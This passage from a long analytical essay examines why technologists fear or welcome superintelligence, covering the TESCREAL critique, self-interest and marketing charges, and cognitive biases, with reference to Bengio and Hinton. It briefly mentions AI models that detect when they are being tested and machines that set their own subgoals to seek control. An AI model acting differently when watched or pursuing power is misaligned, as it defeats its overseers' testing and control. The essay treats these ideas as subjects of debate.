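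None of these critics measured projection. A researcher could ask technologists how much they value dominance and how far they think intelligence explains success, then see whether the answers predict who fears superintelligence or who looks forward to it. Even a strong link would not weaken Russell's argument about the coffee robot.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a bundle of seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL, drives companies' race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres explains that many of the people they were writing about belonged to several of these movements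 at once, and that listing every movement each time had become unmanageable. Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, centred on the Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring about the singularity |
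| Cosmism (in its modern form) | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, as LessWrong's members try to |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the case made by Gebru and Torres, who draw on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, from Francis Galton in the nineteenth century onwards, tried to improve the human stock over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Second-wave eugenicists, from the 1990s, hoped to use genetic engineering and other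 new technologies to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres connect the waves through transhumanism, which first-wave eugenicists developed. Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society.

Gebru and Torres also point to shared members, attitudes and money. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and IQ Gebru and Torres consider racist. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' preoccupation with IQ to the early eugenicists. Billionaires who share the movements' ideologies or vision of the future have given them tens of billions of dollars.

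Gebru told Truthdig that she had expected a subtle connection between eugenics and AGI and was surprised to find a direct one. Her example is Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI in a 2007 book and also wrote a Cosmist manifesto. In her reading, he wants AGI to create beings that are no longer human.

The paper's charge of self-interest is mainly about safety. As Jaiswal reports it, companies that describe AGI as a threat to humanity can call themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products, concentrating power and escaping responsibility for present harms. Gebru and Torres add that nobody can design proper tests for a machine meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with definite, limited uses. This last argument does not depend on the history of transhumanism.

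Gebru and Torres have strong evidence that the movements share people, money and intellectual origins, but it is harder to show that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold such views. A company might pursue AGI simply because a machine that could do most office work would be extremely valuable. Chinese companies are racing too, and few of their leaders have any known connection with rationalism or effective altruism.

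The eugenic ancestry also proves less than it may seem to. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers in Gebru's field use every day without adopting Galton's opinions. Descent from eugenicists is a good reason to check whether a movement has kept their prejudices, and the statements that Gebru and Torres quote are evidence that some of its members have. But transhumanists generally want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves, while many eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could have children. Torres replies that such a "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice, but that is a prediction about how people would use the technology, and the movement's origins can't show whether it is correct.

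### Hughes's reply and Brennan's

The sociologist James Hughes, who traces transhumanism to the Enlightenment, and the researcher Eli Sennesh answered the thesis in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They object that the acronym lumps movements with different and often opposing politics into one sinister project and leaves out a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. They returned to the dispute on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

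Hughes is a counterexample to the idea that transhumanism must serve the rich. In *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* (2021), he recalls that when he discovered the transhumanists in the 1990s, he loved their enthusiasm but disliked their neglect of social justice. He then developed a social democratic version. The Technoprogressive Declaration, which he and about a dozen other futurists wrote in Paris in 2014, calls for a guaranteed income, healthcare and access to anti-ageing treatments for everyone. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, a later programme from the institute Hughes directs, also proposes breaking up technology monopolies and experimenting with public ownership of the most powerful AI models. Owners of AI companies would lose a great deal under these policies.

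The left wing is small, however. Just over a hundred people and organisations endorsed the declaration, and Hughes admitted in 2021 that only a few thinkers used the word "technoprogressive". In *Left Transhumanism*, an interview, he also recalls that when money from Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor, began to reach the World Transhumanist Association, members started talking about seasteading, or building independent communities at sea. Hughes worried that only people who could reach an offshore island would get the new medicine. His account supports Gebru and Torres on one point, since it suggests that a donor's money can change what a movement talks about.

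Ozy Brennan thinks the acronym has a different merit, which is that it can help an outsider notice assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's essay in a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen believes that delaying AI will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. Brennan compares the outsider to a medieval peasant, who might notice that Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted.

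Brennan argues that Torres wrongly treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as a believer in all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also argues that Torres and longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whether or not they care about people who will live in a million years. Torres, who also supports a moratorium on AI research, told Truthdig that the movements' accelerationists and doomers share a vision of utopia and differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If so, their shared ideology cannot explain why one side wants to speed up AI development and the other wants to stop it.

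*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, traces critics' attack on "millenarian" technologists to theological arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. Dismissing Gebru and Torres's criticism because of that history would be the genetic fallacy.

### Beliefs that suit their holders

Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) focuses more on what people gain from these ideas than on the ideas' origins. When an interviewer asked him why rich technologists accept claims he considers ridiculous, he answered that the claims excuse "the things that they already want to do and say". A billionaire who wants to expand a company can believe that its growth will save humanity and that he is the hero of the story. He is surrounded by flatterers and has little reason to question himself. Becker thinks convenient beliefs are easier to hold sincerely,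 a form of motivated reasoning, and does not accuse such people of lying.

Becker also avoids the genetic fallacy. He wrote the book partly because other critics dismissed Kurzweil and Yudkowsky without explaining in detail why their forecasts were wrong, and he tries to give the scientific objections separately. His psychological claim is plausible, but he does not test it, and it fits some people much better than others. Belief in a coming paradise gives Andreessen a reason to do what he already does for a living, while Yudkowsky's beliefs led him to oppose the technology he had set out to build.

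Becker answers that a person who is certain of either paradise or catastrophe will see everyone else as an obstacle and seek as much power as possible. Yudkowsky's belief does give him a heroic role and an institute that depends on donors who share it. But if both hope and dread count as self-serving, self-interest does not help predict which of them a technologist will feel.

Nathalie Maréchal's essay of September 2026 gives a concrete example of this charge. In June, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now includes his AI company xAI, sold shares to the public and briefly made him the world's first trillionaire. Maréchal says a major part of its pitch to investors depends on the claim that the industry is close to creating AGI or superintelligence. Since such a machine would supposedly solve all of humanity's problems, building it becomes both a moral duty and "the investment opportunity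 of a lifetime". She argues that this belief lets a few very rich men present their pursuit of power as a service to everyone.

Musk gains when investors expect superintelligence soon. At Davos in early 2026, he predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. SpaceX wrote its prospectus to sell shares, so the prospectus is weak evidence of private belief, as are the essays by Altman and Zuckerberg. Maréchal calls the claim hype and also says that powerful people sincerely believe it. Both can be true, but hype and sincere belief call for different remedies. Penalties for misleading investors might deter a cynic, but a sincere believer would expect events to prove him right.

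### Technologists who welcome a successor

Some technologists accept that AI will replace humanity and do not regard this as a disaster. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the training of machines by trial and reward, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. He told his audience that "we should not resist succession". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he set out his reasons for thinking it inevitable:

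- No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole and could arrange a different outcome.
- Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton allows that the successors might be augmented humans as well as machines. He said people should be proud to be starting "this great transition in the universe", and compared AI to children whose parents should not try to control their lives.

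Each step of Sutton's argument is open to doubt. Countries have agreed to ban biological weapons without a world government. Clever beings do not always pursue power, as Cegłowski's example of his roommate and Pinker's essay illustrate, though Omohundro's argument supports Sutton here. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. People who think it inevitable can still prepare for it as they would for an earthquake. Sutton's position still matters to the charge of projection, because he expects AI to take power and is not afraid of it. His forecast overlaps a good deal with Yudkowsky's, and they differ most sharply over whether to welcome the result.

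Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes watching Page argue with Musk at a party in California. According to Tegmark, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. When Musk objected, Page called him "speciesist", meaning prejudiced against silicon-based minds. Musk has told the story too, and has given it as a reason for helping to found OpenAI as a rival to Google. Musk benefits from being seen as a defender of humanity, and he had donated to Tegmark's institute, so neither man is a disinterested witness. Page has not published the argument himself.

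Nobody knows how common this view is. The best-known surveys of AI researchers include questions about how likely human extinction is, but not about whether respondents would mind if AI replaced humanity. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has said that a small minority of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction thought it acceptable or even good. His estimate comes from memory, and people who discuss extinction with a safety researcher are not a random sample. A proper survey would need to distinguish between people who want machines to replace humanity, those who expect a gradual merger, and those who think only that AI might one day deserve moral consideration.

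People who welcome an AI successor to humanity have a reason to keep building AI even if the danger is real. Two technologists could agree that AI has a one in five chance of displacing humanity, even if one of them hopes that it does. Researchers who study how technologists judge risk should therefore ask about their values as well as their forecasts.

### Whether talk of doom is marketing

Many sceptics think AI companies spread fear of their own products on purpose. A company that warns its machine could end the world also implies that the machine is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors and customers. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related charge about the promise of AGI, calling chatbots brilliant marketing for the idea that much larger advances will come suddenly and soon. If the warnings are mainly marketing, we would expect them to come from people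 who profit from them. We would also expect companies to sound more alarmed in public than in private, and few people to repeat the warnings when doing so harms their own interests.

Jacob Coxon gave up his prospective shares in Anthropic when he resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in their race to superintelligence, and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before they own their shares. He therefore left with none while the company was preparing to go public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

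Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest in the industry, but his warning was unlikely to raise the value of those shares. Fortune reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which few shareholders in an AI company would want.

Coxon also denied that companies exaggerate their fear. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the industry understates its alarm, though outsiders cannot check those private conversations. However, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan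 yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Marketers might want customers to hear that AI is powerful and that Anthropic is the company to trust with it, but Hubinger's reply undermines the claim about trust.

Before Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo also put money at risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. Turing, Good and Yudkowsky's institute had no AI products, and they gave the same warning before there was anything to sell.

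These cases show that at least some of the fear is sincere, but not that it is accurate, because people can make sacrifices for false beliefs. Coxon's evidence is also less direct than his posts suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was also struck by models that detect when someone is testing them, and by the recent break-ins. Other people can assess these reasons for concern without knowing Coxon's motives.

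One researcher's sincerity also doesn't show that a chief executive is sincere, and a company can use a fear that its staff honestly feel. Solnit notes that some people suspected a publicity stunt even in Coxon's case, because many people find power exciting even when it is destructive. She takes their suspicion as a sign of how little they trust the industry. The marketing charge is most plausible when a company's leaders combine a warning with a sales pitch, and least plausible when someone gives up money to contradict them.

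### Which way money pushes

An AI company has financial reasons to exaggerate what its products can do and to play down the harm they might cause, since danger brings lawsuits, regulation and nervous customers. Makers of cigarettes and leaded petrol spent decades denying that their products were dangerous. If money alone determined what companies say, we would expect AI companies to do the same. Instead, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

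Self-interest can explain the statement too. In the same month, Altman asked US senators to require licences for the most powerful models, which might have burdened smaller competitors more than OpenAI. But self-interest can equally explain the opposite opinion. Andreessen, who says delay is the real danger, invests in AI companies that a pause would hurt. LeCun was working for Facebook when he told the public not to fear the Terminator. Knowing a technologist's financial motive is therefore not enough to tell whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger.

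Rivalry may distort judgment more than the wish to impress investors does. Coxon told Mills that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive at Anthropic and could help justify pressing ahead. Someone with that fear can admit the technology is dangerous and still conclude that their own company must build it first. This resembles Becker's claim that people believe what excuses them, but here the excuse depends on taking the danger seriously.

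Money may also change who joins. Mills reported in an earlier *Scoop* that in August 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that people were coming to the company for the wrong reasons, and that candidates were asked bluntly about money in interviews. If more of its staff join to get rich, the average opinion inside the company could shift without anyone changing their mind. So although company staff often make bolder forecasts than outsiders, comparing the two groups would not be enough to show how money affects judgment. A researcher would need to follow the same people as they gain or lose a stake in AI, and record separately how powerful they expect it to become, how dangerous they think it is, and whether they want it built.

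## The view that the arguments persuade and psychology favours disbelief

Each explanation so far accounts for a technologist's belief whether or not the belief is true. Many transhumanists and many people who fear AI say they simply came across an argument, looked for a flaw and could not find one. Some add that their opponents are the ones with a psychological problem, because people find it comforting to accept death and to assume that no catastrophe is coming.

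### Death as a dragon

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a dragon that eats ten thousand old people every evening. Every attempt to kill the dragon has failed, so people have learned to live with it. Some promise frightened people a second life without dragons, and others argue that being eaten is part of being human. The dragon grows until it needs a hundred thousand people a day, and the king builds a railway to deliver them on time.

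Engineers design a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality says it is a blessing that life is finite. Bostrom took the adviser's phrases mostly word for word from real opponents of life extension, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass. Then a small boy says that the dragon is bad and that he wants his grandmother back, and the crowd sides with the engineers. Twelve years later, the king refuses to stop the last trainload of victims, and soon afterwards the missile kills the dragon. The king then asks why the work started so late.

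The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom doesn't blame earlier generations for accepting it, since they could do nothing about it and were wise to seek peace of mind. But he thinks research might now find a way to slow or stop ageing, so he calls stories that encourage acceptance "fatal barriers to urgently needed action". He estimates that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, so a cure that came one year sooner would save more people than lived in Canada at the time.

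On this view, the comforting belief is that death is acceptable, and transhumanists have given it up. Terror management theory is consistent with this, because believing that death is natural could reduce fear as well as hoping to be uploaded could. But Bostrom gives no evidence about why most people accept death, and some may have concluded that they can't avoid it.

His story also settles matters that are uncertain in real life. The missile works, whereas Bostrom concedes that scientists do not agree on whether anyone can halt ageing, even in principle. If nobody can, accepting death is still good advice. Killing the dragon also has few bad effects, while an end to ageing could keep a dictator in power for centuries. The fable works better against the argument that death must be good for people because it is natural and has always happened, since the dragon had always eaten people too.

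### The reversal test

People with a status quo bias prefer things as they are merely because they are that way. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) cites, as evidence that the bias is common, a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

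Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias lies behind much opposition to human enhancement. Their test is to ask someone who thinks raising a trait would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes must explain why the present level is best. A trait such as lifespan could take many values, and very few of them can be better than the values on either side, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if people already had one of those few. If the objector has no explanation, Bostrom and Ord think we should suspect status quo bias.

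They apply the test to the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that a much longer life might be worth less to the person living it. It then asked whether lifespans had already grown too long, and said it would not favour shortening them. If people typically have 70 healthy years, a council member who opposes both 80 and 60 needs a reason why 70 is better than either.

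The member could say that evolution may have found the best lifespan, but evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make people's lives go well. The member could also say that pensions and careers would need rearranging, but society would have to do that only once and would keep the extra years. Longer lives might have effects nobody foresees, but those could be good as well as bad. These replies are not conclusive, but given them, the member has to weigh the disadvantages of longer lives against the benefits instead of treating 70 as obviously right.

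Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with all these reasons at once. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and most people would agree to use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back into the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would probably have been good to raise it without the poison.

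Some opponents of enhancement pass the test. People have enough reason to oppose making everyone four inches taller, because it would bring no obvious benefit and they would have to replace their clothes and alter their buildings. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, but he also seems to think parents already control their children too much, so he is not defending the status quo.

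Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents can also accuse enthusiasts of a bias towards novelty. More seriously for transhumanism, the test becomes less decisive as the proposed change gets bigger, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. It therefore supports ten extra years of health more strongly than a thousand. It has little bearing on mind uploading, which does not raise or lower anything on a scale.

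### Why people may underrate catastrophe

Yudkowsky (2008) made the corresponding case about danger in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. The chapter collects experiments and field studies on how people misjudge risk. Nearly all of these studies sampled students or the general public, and none was about AI.

Reliance on past experience is the bias that most directly produces disbelief. Research from 1962 suggested that people who managed land on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. Later research found that dams and levees could raise the average yearly damage, because people took fewer precautions once the small floods stopped, and the rare large floods then did much more harm. Yudkowsky infers that people probably underrate the risk of human extinction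 because it has never happened. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural disasters rarely kill off a species like ours, but it is weak evidence about a machine that nobody has built before.

People also judge how dangerous a technology is by their general feeling about it. In a study by Finucane and colleagues, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had larger benefits then rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky recognised this in himself. He had once expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and AI caused him "not the least anxiety". If other technologists are like him, great hopes for AI would make them underestimate its dangers, whereas critics who trace fear of AI to transhumanism suspect the opposite.

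Neglect of scale is a failure to care much more about a problem when it is much larger. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, people would pay only four times as much to remove a risk from chlorinated drinking water when the stated risk was 600 times as large. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can feel a million times more grief for a million deaths than for one.

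Other people's calm can also make a danger look less serious. In a well-known experiment, smoke came under the door of a room where people were sitting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is acting on an existential risk may also be judging the danger by how others react.

Reliance on experience can make someone think a disaster improbable. Neglect of scale explains inaction better than it explains disbelief, because a person may fully accept that AI could kill everyone and still feel no more urgency than they would about a local flood. Yudkowsky also describes biases that exaggerate danger, such as the tendency to judge a vivid scenario likelier than a vague one. He admits that nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk, so his chapter gives good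 reasons to expect some people to underrate the risk but cannot show whether underrating it is more common than exaggerating it.

### Bengio's and Hinton's changes of mind

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected AI researchers, say they dismissed the danger for years. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which current AI depends.

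In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio says that in 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book about losing control of AI and followed the argument, but didn't let it affect how he felt about his career. He went on "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a couple of months its command of language had impressed him so much that he began to revise his forecast. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and now gave it a 90% chance of arriving in 5 to 20 years.

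Bengio says the conclusion was hard to accept because it made him question the value of his work and his own worth. He writes that most people want to see themselves as good, and would rather find a reassuring argument than face the thought that they have helped build something terrible. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing you had been building a bomb. He wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

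By October 2026 Bengio was describing his earlier self more harshly. In an open letter to AI researchers, he says that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he had to believe to keep doing work he loved (Bengio, 2026).

Bengio's admission of bias deserves attention, but he is explaining his past after changing sides. In 2023 he also recalled that the systems in his laboratory had been so poor compared with people that it was hard to feel threatened by them. That was a reasonable ground for doubting the danger, and he can't know how much of his confidence came from it and how much from a wish to carry on with his work. The 2026 letter was also an appeal to staff to leave the leading AI companies and join efforts such as his own. He now runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million when he wrote,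 so his sense of having a worthwhile career may now depend on the danger being real.

Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, gives reasons for worrying about AI that are mostly about the machines. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalls that neural networks were so primitive 20 or 30 years ago that it seemed silly to worry about them becoming cleverer than people. He told The Spectator that he had "kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence. He was shocked by a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny.

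Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports the argument behind Hinton's change of view. Many copies of a digital model can run on different computers, and all of them can have what any one of them learns, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, adds that speech carries only about 39 bits a second. Hinton concludes that digital intelligence may be better than biological intelligence. Like Russell, he also worries that machines able to set their own subgoals will seek more control.

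Newspapers reported that Hinton partly regretted his life's work, but Joshua Rothman, who interviewed him at length for the *New Yorker*, told WNYC Studios that Hinton did not. By November 2026, Hinton was saying that humans might turn out to have been better off without AI (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Readers can assess his argument about copying regardless of how he feels. It is good evidence that machines can pool what they learn far faster than people can, but not that they would seek control.

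Bengio and Hinton both changed their minds against their own interests, so the wish to protect their life's work cannot explain their new view. It may explain why they took so long to reach it. But LeCun had the same training and saw the same systems, and he did not change his mind. People who cite only Bengio and Hinton are choosing the two of the three prizewinners who agree with them.

### Psychological charges on both sides

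In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) survey the objections to worrying about AI. They separate denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. They group the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". In their view, people who say there is plenty of time are under an illusion, and people who cannot picture sudden progress lack imagination. They attribute a lack of urgency to a lack of education.

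Sorting objections this way assumes that all of them are mistakes. The computer scientist Michael Littman, for example, said in 2015 that designing safety mechanisms before anyone understood general AI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He added that it was fine to raise awareness and explore the possibilities. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put him under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", which is not what he said. Littman's point has since lost most of its force because engineers now have powerful systems on which to test safety measures, a change that no diagnosis of Littman could have predicted.

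In their survey's introduction, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but they later say that nobody can fairly judge whether a sceptic has a hidden motive. They also answer a charge against their own side, that safety research is a scheme to collect money. They reply that even if safety proved easy and every safety researcher lost their job, humanity would still be better off for having checked. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't establish why any particular person does it.

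Meindertsma and Ivanov are more even-handed. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and Igor Ivanov is a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. Their published dialogue starts from the premise that people in AI safety have biases and coping mechanisms like anyone else, and it covers psychological reasons for expecting doom as well as for ignoring it. Newspaper and magazine debate is usually rougher. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers of *The Nation* to be afraid. The word "deniers" implies that the evidence is settled and that people disagree only because they refuse to face it.

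Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make a person reason worse. People tend to demand stronger evidence for conclusions they dislike than for ones they like. He cites experiments by Taber and Lodge on gun control and affirmative action, in which politically knowledgeable students were more biased than others because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. Similarly, a reader who learns about another bias has one more way to dismiss an opponent. The warning applies to Yudkowsky's own followers, who study biases as a hobby, at least as much as to their critics.

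### What an explanation of belief can show

Yudkowsky advises finding an opponent's factual errors before discussing their psychology, and asking why the psychology matters if there are none. This is the usual objection to the genetic fallacy. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is useless for finding a room's temperature, but the room may well be at 20 degrees.

The thermometer example also shows why it can be reasonable to ask where a belief came from. Someone who learns that the thermometer is stuck should stop treating its reading as evidence. Similarly, people often treat experts' beliefs as evidence, and a psychological explanation of those beliefs can weaken that evidence.

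Suppose a claim starts with a 10% probability of being true, and a group of experts would come to believe it with 90% probability if it were true and 10% probability if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true, and the group believes 90 of them. The other 900 are false, and the group believes 90 of those too. Half of the claims the group believes are therefore true, so learning that the group believes a claim raises its probability from 10% to 50%.

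Now suppose the claim is so appealing that the group would believe it with probability 0.6 even if it were false. The group still believes 90 of the true claims, but now also believes 540 of the false ones. Only 90 of the 630 claims it believes are true, so its belief raises the probability that the claim is true to about 14%. The table shows two more cases.

| Kind of group | Chance of believing a true claim | Chance of believing a false claim | Probability after learning that the group believes it |
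|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Attracted to the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Would believe it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Reluctant to believe it | 0.5 | 0.02 | 74% |

A claim's appeal alone never lowers its probability below the original 10%. To go below 10%, a critic would have to show that the group is more likely to believe the claim when it is false than when it is true, and wishful thinking does not usually have that effect. A critic who commits the genetic fallacy overlooks this.

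The last row shows why a reluctant convert is so persuasive. But the 74% figure applies only to someone chosen before anyone knew what they would conclude. Among thousands of AI researchers, a few would probably convert even if the danger were imaginary, and journalists would interview those few.

The arithmetic limits the charge against sceptics just as much. If this claim started with a probability of 10%, and a careful group that rejects nine in ten false claims and only one in ten true ones rejected it, the probability would fall to about 1%. If the biases Yudkowsky describes led the group to reject six in ten true claims, and still nine in ten false ones, its rejection would lower the probability only to about 7%. Bias among sceptics is therefore a reason to take less comfort from their confidence, but it is not evidence for the claim.

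Independent arguments have the same force whatever a group hopes or fears. A test result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds of the claim by four. By itself, the result raises the probability of the claim from 10% to about 31%. Combined with the careful group's belief, it raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and combined with the attracted group's belief, from 14% to 40%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities for technologists, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning.

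Even a heavily discounted probability can be high enough to act on. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and prepare for it, which did not require believing that one was likely.

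### When the charge still matters

Most people cannot check the arguments about AI for themselves. A voter or minister who hears that superintelligence is near has to decide whom to trust. The experts' belief is most of the evidence they have, so for them the difference between 50% and 14% is large. Yudkowsky argues that readers of any paper estimating the risk of a catastrophe likewise have to trust that the researchers did not look a little harder for mistakes in the calculations that were heading towards an unwelcome answer.

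Such selective checking can mislead even a reader who follows every step. Researchers who want a conclusion to be true may publish ten sound arguments for it and never look for the one that counts against it. Their motive doesn't weaken any of the ten, but together the ten give a false impression. Reading people who want the opposite conclusion helps, because they have a reason to look for the missing argument.

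Counting believers can mislead in a similar way. If one book convinced a hundred researchers, their opinions are not independent evidence, and a reader who has already assessed the book should give their agreement little extra weight.

Motives also matter when a premise rests on judgment alone. Hinton's claim that digital models can copy what they learn is easy to check, but nobody can yet check Good's premise that each improvement in machine intelligence will not make the next one much harder to find, because it concerns machines that do not exist. Bengio says that researchers have no experience with machines smarter than people from which to calculate what is safe, and must reason more like social scientists. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about enhancement, saying that people judge both its effects and the value of those effects partly by intuition. Two people who agree on every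 published result could still estimate the chance of losing control of AI at 5% and 50%. An outsider who learns that one of them has built a career on the answer has good reason to give that person's estimate less weight, whether the career is in warning about AI or in selling it.

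## Do stories change what researchers and the public believe?

When nobody can calculate the odds of a disaster, people judge them partly by what they can imagine, and much of what they can imagine about superintelligence comes from novels and films. In an account quoted by the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that audiences build their picture of the world from a story's fiction as well as its facts. This "synthetic experience" mixes with what they know and can displace it. Someone who has watched Skynet attack humanity several times may then feel that they know how military computers behave.

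### What AI researchers read

For *What AI researchers read* (2022), the literary scholar Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They found that literature plays a part in six areas of AI research. Dillon gives examples of each in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022).

| Area | Example from the interviews |
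|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on networks think about a cooler interface |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to be a real-life Susan Calvin |
| Community | A research centre named two common areas after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she should read them |
| Communication | Researchers use films such as *The Terminator* as a starting point for explaining how real AI differs |
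| Ethical thinking | Andrei Tarkovsky's films helped one researcher think about minds |
| Imagining future societies | Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy offered models of how people might live |

The stories that mattered most in the field seemed to be mainly by white British and American men. Dillon worries that a shared taste for these stories may keep other people out of the field.

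She also thinks clear cases of a story leading directly to an invention are very rare. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a magazine, though people often credit his fiction. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, did spend six months trying to design a space elevator like the one in Clarke's fiction, without success.

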